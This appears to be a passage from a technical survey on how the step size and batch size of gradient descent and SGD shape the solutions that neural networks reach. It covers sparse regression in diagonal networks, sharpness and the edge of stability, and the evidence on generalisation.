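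When SGD ran at a step size just below its own limit, all the weights fluctuated by similar amounts, and SGD recovered the sparse solution. Even and colleagues compare these fluctuations to label noise, which earlier work had shown to lead diagonal networks to sparse solutions. Consistent with this comparison, larger steps lowered the trace of the Hessian at SGD's solutions, as label noise does, whereas they lowered the sharpness at gradient descent's solutions.

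### Inputs with a non-zero mean

*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (Nacson, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2022) found that large full-batch steps can help gradient descent find sparse solutions when the features do not average to zero. The paper explains this through stability, proving that some weighted sum of the absolute weights is bounded at any minimum where gradient descent can settle.

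A short calculation produces one such bound. Since the Hessian at a zero-loss solution is the mean of the matrices ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the mean output gradient. If feature j has mean mⱼ over the data, this squared length is

Σⱼ mⱼ²(uⱼ² + vⱼ²) ≥ 2 Σⱼ mⱼ²|βⱼ|.

Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which requires

Σⱼ mⱼ²|βⱼ| ≤ 1/η.

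If the means are all equal and non-zero, a large step size forces Σⱼ|βⱼ| to be small, wherever the run starts. Nacson and colleagues accordingly find that large steps can lead to sparse solutions even when the initialisation is so large that gradient flow would approximately minimise the sum of squares.

If the means are zero, the bound is empty. For SGD with single examples the stability condition tr H ≤ 2/η still gives a useful bound, because the trace is at least 2Σⱼqⱼ|βⱼ|, where qⱼ is the mean square of feature j. Hence

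Σⱼ qⱼ|βⱼ| ≤ 1/η,

whether or not the features average to zero.

The effective initialisation leads to the same distinction. When the inputs have a large mean, the full-batch gradient and each single-example gradient initially point mainly along the mean vector m. If all the means are equal, gradient descent and SGD shrink every feature about equally. When Even and colleagues repeated their 20-example experiment with every feature's mean set to 5, the two algorithms behaved alike, and large steps helped both.

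The effect of shifting the inputs also depends on the shape of their mean m. If m is orthogonal to β\*, Even and colleagues expect the shift not to affect the solution. If m is non-zero only on the useful features, large full-batch steps should again hurt, because the shrinkage is concentrated on those features.

The two accounts agree on which data let gradient descent benefit from large steps. However, stability only limits where gradient descent can end up, while the effective initialisation determines which solution it reaches.

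### The dependence on the whole run

αⱼ and bⱼ depend on every gradient of the run, so they can be computed exactly only after the run has finished, when β is already known. Any solution trivially minimises the divergence from itself, so the minimisation problem would have little content without the formulas for αⱼ and bⱼ. It is useful because these formulas show how the step size and the batch size affect each feature. Determining how the gains are distributed still requires experiments or rough estimates, such as the one based on the first gradient.

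Even and colleagues prove convergence for step sizes up to a small constant (1/64 in the proof) divided by the product of the size of the solution's weights and the largest curvature of a minibatch loss in β. The most striking differences between gradient descent and SGD occur at step sizes far above this range, near the edge of stability, where the theorem describes the limit only if the run converges.

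Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended the analysis to any number of layers D. In the simplest version all layers share one positive vector u, so βⱼ = uⱼᴰ. For three or more layers, gradient descent converges to the non-negative zero-loss solution that minimises

Σⱼ [(β₀,ⱼ^(−(D−2)/D) + δⱼ)βⱼ − (D/2)βⱼ^(2/D)],

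where β₀,ⱼ is the initial weight and δⱼ collects the effects of the finite steps. Their formulas imply that δⱼ is never negative, so finite steps can only raise the cost of a weight, just as they do with two layers when the steps are small. To allow negative weights, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut train the difference of two such models and give each its own perturbed initialisation. With two layers, this absorbs the shift b. In the two-feature example, the initial values of the parts that grow are effectively multiplied by 0.61 and 0.19, which accounts exactly for the modest change in the solution.

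They bound the length of the vector δ by a constant times the largest step size. Earlier results for deep diagonal networks treated gradient descent as an approximation to gradient flow, and needed either exponentially small steps or an exponentially large error term. The new bound doesn't determine δ in advance, because δ also depends on all the iterates. Sparse recovery works best with small initial weights, but the constant step size that their theorem allows shrinks as those weights get smaller. Their experiments suggest that larger steps also converge. For SGD, they prove that the loss goes to zero with probability 1.

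When the number of features d is very large, the course of an SGD run can become predictable. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) study SGD that draws a fresh Gaussian example at every step, with the scaled step size held fixed as d grows. They show that the expected loss and the trace of its Hessian divided by d follow deterministic curves. Over a number of steps proportional to d, the two quantities deviate from these curves by at most order d^(−ε), for any ε below 1/2. Solving a differential equation gives the curves without running SGD. In simulations, they remained accurate even at step sizes too large for convergence. In some runs the loss rose sharply while the curvature dropped, which a small-step approximation would miss.

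García Malaxechebarría and colleagues also prove that, for step sizes below a fixed constant, the loss in the continuous limit falls to zero exponentially fast in a version of the network where each weight is a difference of two squares and all parameters start at 1. But when SGD trains on fresh examples and every feature varies, only the true β has zero expected loss, so there is no choice between solutions. The curves therefore predict how fast SGD learns and how curved the loss is along the way, but not which solution SGD selects when it keeps reusing a small data set.

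## Does the bias improve predictions on new data?

In sparse regression, larger steps could raise the test loss of gradient descent while lowering that of SGD, so changing the solution does not always improve predictions. Three claims need separate evidence: finite steps change which solution training reaches, the new solution is flatter, and it predicts new data better. The running example (1 − xy)²/2 supports the first two but cannot support the third. Gradient descent moves towards flatter minima, but every minimum on the curve xy = 1 computes the same function and therefore makes the same predictions.

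### Adding the penalty explicitly

One way to test the third claim is to keep the step size small and add the penalty from the modified loss to the training loss. Barrett and Dherin did this in 2020 as a control, because changing the step size also changes other things about a run. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added multiple of ‖∇L‖², the penalty for full-batch gradient descent, which raised test accuracy by more than 12%. They describe the result as an initial demonstration.

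Their other evidence is that, among their MNIST networks that fitted the training data exactly, larger steps and wider layers correlated with higher test accuracy.

Smith and colleagues tested the SGD penalty in more detail on the small Wide-ResNet from their other CIFAR-10 experiments. They added λ/4 times the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradients to the loss and trained for 6,400 epochs at a step size of 2⁻⁹. Test accuracy rose with λ up to 2⁻⁶ and then fell. Without the added penalty, the best step size was also 2⁻⁶, as one would expect if the penalty accounts for the benefit of large steps.

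The added penalty also made large steps less useful. Without it, test accuracy peaked at a step size 16 times the one that maximized training accuracy. With λ = 2⁻⁶, both peaked at a step size of 2⁻⁸.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced each SGD step with n steps of size η/n on the same minibatch. To first order in η, this leaves the average movement and the noise unchanged, but it divides the implicit penalty by n. On a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16, even though the n = 16 run made 16 times as many updates.

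These experiments show that penalising gradients can improve test accuracy without large steps, but they are weaker evidence that large steps help for the same reason. The derivation of the penalty assumes that the step size times the number of minibatches per epoch is small. This product is about 3 even at η = 2⁻⁹, so the derivation is unreliable at these step sizes. Smith and colleagues also used weight decay and data augmentation, and reported the highest test accuracy reached during each run, averaged over the best five of seven runs. They caution that the penalty may not help on every model and data set.

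### Low sharpness against small norm

More recently, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues varied the step size itself in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025). They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent on more than a dozen combinations of architecture, data set and loss. They trained their basic network, which had three layers of 200 rectified units, on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They also used convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Within each combination, every run started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss.

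The results changed at a critical step size of about 2 divided by the highest sharpness along gradient flow. Below it, the final sharpness and the sum of absolute parameter values barely depended on the step size η. The parameters still ended some distance from where gradient flow ended, so finite steps changed the solution without making it flatter. Above the critical step size, the final sharpness fell roughly as 2/η with the squared loss, while the sum of absolute parameter values rose roughly linearly with η.

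Matveev and colleagues report that going above the critical step size always lowered the test error, but on MNIST with the squared loss, the error fell and then rose again as the step size grew. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. They interpret it as a trade-off between low sharpness and small norm. The curves cannot establish that either quantity causes the change in test error, because changing the step size affects both quantities and much else.

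Their proof uses a model small enough to separate the two. It fits one example with positive features xᵢ and target y, using the prediction Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ and half the squared error. Write cᵢ = wᵢ²xᵢ for the contribution of feature i. At zero loss the contributions add up to y, and

Σᵢ wᵢ² = Σᵢ cᵢ/xᵢ,

sharpness = 4 Σᵢ xᵢ²wᵢ² = 4 Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ.

The first sum is the norm of the regression weights wᵢ². It is smallest when only the largest feature contributes, while the sharpness is smallest when only the smallest feature contributes.

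For the input (1, 2) and target 2, the regression weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm are (0, 1), with sharpness 16. The flattest solution is (2, 0), with sharpness 8. Suppose the true weights are (2/3, 2/3), which also fit the example. Neither solution matches them. On new inputs with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is 0.56 for the small-norm solution and 2.22 for the flattest one.

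The preprint's calculation of test error wrongly equates the sum of the weights with their Euclidean length, but its qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. When all the true weights are equal, the best fit spreads the weight over all features, and the small-norm solution usually has lower test error than the flattest one. In a toy classification problem, Matveev and colleagues find the opposite order, with the flattest classifier doing better than the max-margin one.

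### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that sharpness can change without any change in the function. In the running example, this happens when the parameters move along the curve xy = 1. Rescaling the weights has the same effect in networks of rectified units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine the test error of a parameter setting.

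One reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not affect because it measures curvature relative to the size of each parameter. In the product model, we multiply the first row and column of the Hessian by |x| and the second by |y|. On the curve xy = 1 with both weights positive, every entry becomes 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum. Equivalent solutions therefore have the same adaptive sharpness, but this also means that the measure cannot detect the drift towards balance. Matveev and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which even adaptive sharpness had no notable correlation with good test performance, and in several cases sharper solutions did better.

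Another reply is to compare functions instead of parameter settings. If even the flattest parameters that compute a function have sharpness above 2/η, gradient descent cannot stably settle on that function. In the product model, the flattest weights that produce an output p have sharpness 2|p|, so stability requires |p| ≤ 1/η, whichever weights produce it. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) applied this idea to a neural network.

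### How stability limits a function of one input

Their network has a single input x and one hidden layer of rectified units:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, aᵢx + bᵢ) + c.

This function is made of straight pieces. Each unit adds a kink at x = −bᵢ/aᵢ, where the slope changes by |aᵢwᵢ|. Minima with large kinks are sharp, for the same reason that minima with a large product xy are sharp.

Consider a unit with a > 0 and its kink at τ. Let p be the share of training inputs above τ, and m the mean of those inputs. Averaged over the data, the derivatives of the output with respect to w, a and b are pa(m − τ), pwm and pw. Their squares add up to

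p²[a²(m − τ)² + w²(1 + m²)] ≥ 2|aw| · p²(m − τ)√(1 + m²).

The inequality is x² + y² ≥ 2xy again. The constant c has derivative 1. At zero loss the sharpness is at least the squared length of the mean output gradient, so

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 Σ (size of kink) · g(τ).

Here g(τ) is p²(m − τ)√(1 + m²) or the corresponding expression for the inputs below τ, whichever is smaller. Since a stable minimum has sharpness at most 2/η,

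Σ (size of kink) · g(τ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

Mulayoff and colleagues proved this for minima where no kink falls on a training input. Their theorem holds for any width and any starting point, and also applies to SGD. A second theorem allows kinks on training inputs but adds a term.

The limit is much stricter in the middle of the data than near the ends. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With η = 0.1, a single kink can change the slope by at most 68 at x = 0 and about 7,000 at x = 0.8. Outside the range of the data, g is zero, so stability doesn't limit kinks there.

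To illustrate the effect, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network until it was near a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and gradient descent settled at another minimum, where the network's function was visibly smoother. In a run that kept the original step size, the function remained rougher.

Smoothness helps prediction when the training targets contain errors, although a smooth function does not necessarily predict well. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider n targets with random errors that, unlike label noise, stay fixed throughout training. They prove that gradient descent can stably fit these targets exactly only if η is at most of order 1/n². A rough calculation gives the same scaling. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so fitting errors of a fixed size requires slopes of order n. The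 slope then changes by order n at each of n kinks, and these changes add up to order n². The stability bound therefore requires η to be at most of order 1/n².

With larger steps, gradient descent must therefore stop at a non-zero training loss. Qiao and colleagues show that the weighted sum of kinks is then at most 1/η − 1/2 plus a term that depends on the noise and the error of the fit. They also prove that if the slope of the true function has bounded total variation, the mean squared error away from the ends of the data falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data reduces this bound by a factor of about six. This rate is nearly the best possible, and kernel ridge regression cannot match it.

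The theorem about the error assumes that training reaches a loss below the noise variance. Qiao and colleagues observed this in simulations but did not prove it. As they increased the step size in those simulations, the error first fell and then rose, because very large steps made the learned function too smooth to match the true one.

### More than one input

Some limits on the learned function also hold when the input has more than one dimension. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used the fact that the first layer multiplies its weights W by the input x. If v is the gradient of the output with respect to Wx, the gradient with respect to W has length ‖v‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖‖v‖. At a flat interpolating minimum, the gradient with respect to W is small on average, so if W is not too large, the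 function changes slowly around typical training inputs. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the stability analysis of one-hidden-layer networks to inputs with more than one dimension.

But the guarantee of accurate predictions weakens sharply as the number of input features grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025). They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on 512 examples with step size η = 0.5 and up to six input features. As they added features, the training loss fell but the error against the true function rose.

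The factor p² in the one-input bound suggests why. A unit that is active on only a few examples adds little to the sharpness, so it can have large weights. With one input, a unit can single out a few examples only near the two ends of the data, but with many inputs, most of the data can lie near an edge. For example, the shell covering the outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 10% of the ball's volume in one dimension, 47% in six and over 99.9% in a hundred. Many units can then each fit a few examples while the minimum stays flat.

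Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. In their runs with five features, larger steps increased the share of units that were active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the remaining active units grew. A larger step size can therefore tighten the limit on sharpness without stopping the network from fitting noise.

### A threshold that only large steps learn

Ahn and colleagues give an example in which large steps lead to a more useful function. Each input has d coordinates filled with Gaussian noise, plus a spike at one random coordinate. The label, 1 or −1, is the sign of the spike. Their network is

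f(x) = a⁺ Σᵢ max(0, xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σᵢ max(0, −xᵢ + b).

Researchers call b a bias, but "offset" avoids confusion with implicit bias. With b = 0, noise from every coordinate reaches the output. A negative offset turns the rectified units into threshold neurons, which block small values but let the spike through.

Early in training, the noise dominates and the output is close to A·g(b) for both classes, where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻) and g(b) is the average of max(0, z + b) over standard Gaussian z. Since this output doesn't distinguish the classes, training pushes it towards zero. Gradient flow does this mainly by reducing A, and changes b by only order 1/d².

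Gradient descent has another possibility, because A·g(b) is a product. For small A, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

A → (1 − ηd²g(b)²/2) A.

At b = 0, g(b)² is 1/(2π), so A oscillates with growing amplitude when η exceeds 8π/d². Each step of the oscillation lowers b until, as in the product model, the curvature no longer exceeds the stability threshold. Here, that happens when g(b) falls to 2/(d√η) or below. With smaller steps, A settles at zero and b hardly moves.

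For d = 200, the predicted critical step size is 0.00063. Ahn and colleagues trained this network on 300 examples, keeping η times the number of steps the same in every run. The offset began to fall and test accuracy began to rise at around the predicted step size. At η = 0.00025 the offset barely changed, while at η = 0.0025 it fell clearly and the loss oscillated. According to the formula, the offset must be about −0.49 or lower at that larger step size.

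The theorem covers an approximate model of early training, before the network has learned to use the spikes. The improvement in test accuracy was found in experiments. Ahn and colleagues also saw offsets fall alongside an uneven loss in a network that had to learn the spike directions and in ResNet-18 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

### Some examples gain and others lose

An average over all the data can hide opposite effects on different examples. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (June 2026) split training runs into two branches when the sharpness reached 2/η. One branch kept the step size and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved the step size, which raised the threshold to 4/η and left the branch below it until its sharpness had risen again.

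They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss. They followed four groups of 50 training examples. They compared the branches at equal values of η times the number of steps and reported medians over five seeds.

| Group | Description | Branch in which its loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | close to the mean of their class | smaller step size |
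| Boundary points | near neighbours come from both classes | smaller step size |
| Input outliers | artificially moved far from the other class | edge of stability |
| Output outliers | typical images with the wrong label | edge of stability |

Central flows help explain the split. At the edge of stability, oscillation adds a drift −(a/‖∇S‖²)∇S to the average path, where S is the sharpness and a = −∇L·∇S is positive. This drift lowers a group's loss only if that loss falls in the direction of lower sharpness. It adds a positive term, a²/‖∇S‖², to the rate of change of the average training loss, so that loss falls more slowly. If the drift lowers one group's loss, it must therefore raise another's.

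Kwag and colleagues found that a group benefited when its combined gradient lined up with the top Hessian eigenvector and stayed large. When they moved each input outlier the same distance in a random direction, the gradients no longer lined up, and most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradients of the input outliers shrank as the network became confident about them. The output outliers then benefited instead, so the edge of stability mainly sped up the learning of wrong labels.

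The pattern also appeared with other architectures, optimisers and pairs of classes, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. In unmodified CIFAR-10 data, the rank correlation between an example's distance from its class mean and its gradient's alignment to the top eigenvector was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at the edge.

The effects on new data are less certain because Kwag and colleagues tested them with only one seed. On images of cats and dogs, boundary points dominated the top eigenvector, and the branch at the edge of stability was more accurate on 50 test images near the class boundary after slight adversarial changes. When the researchers moved the input outliers farther away, the outliers dominated the eigenvector instead. The branch with the smaller step size then did better on the altered images, while the branch at the edge of stability had the lower loss on distant test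 outliers.
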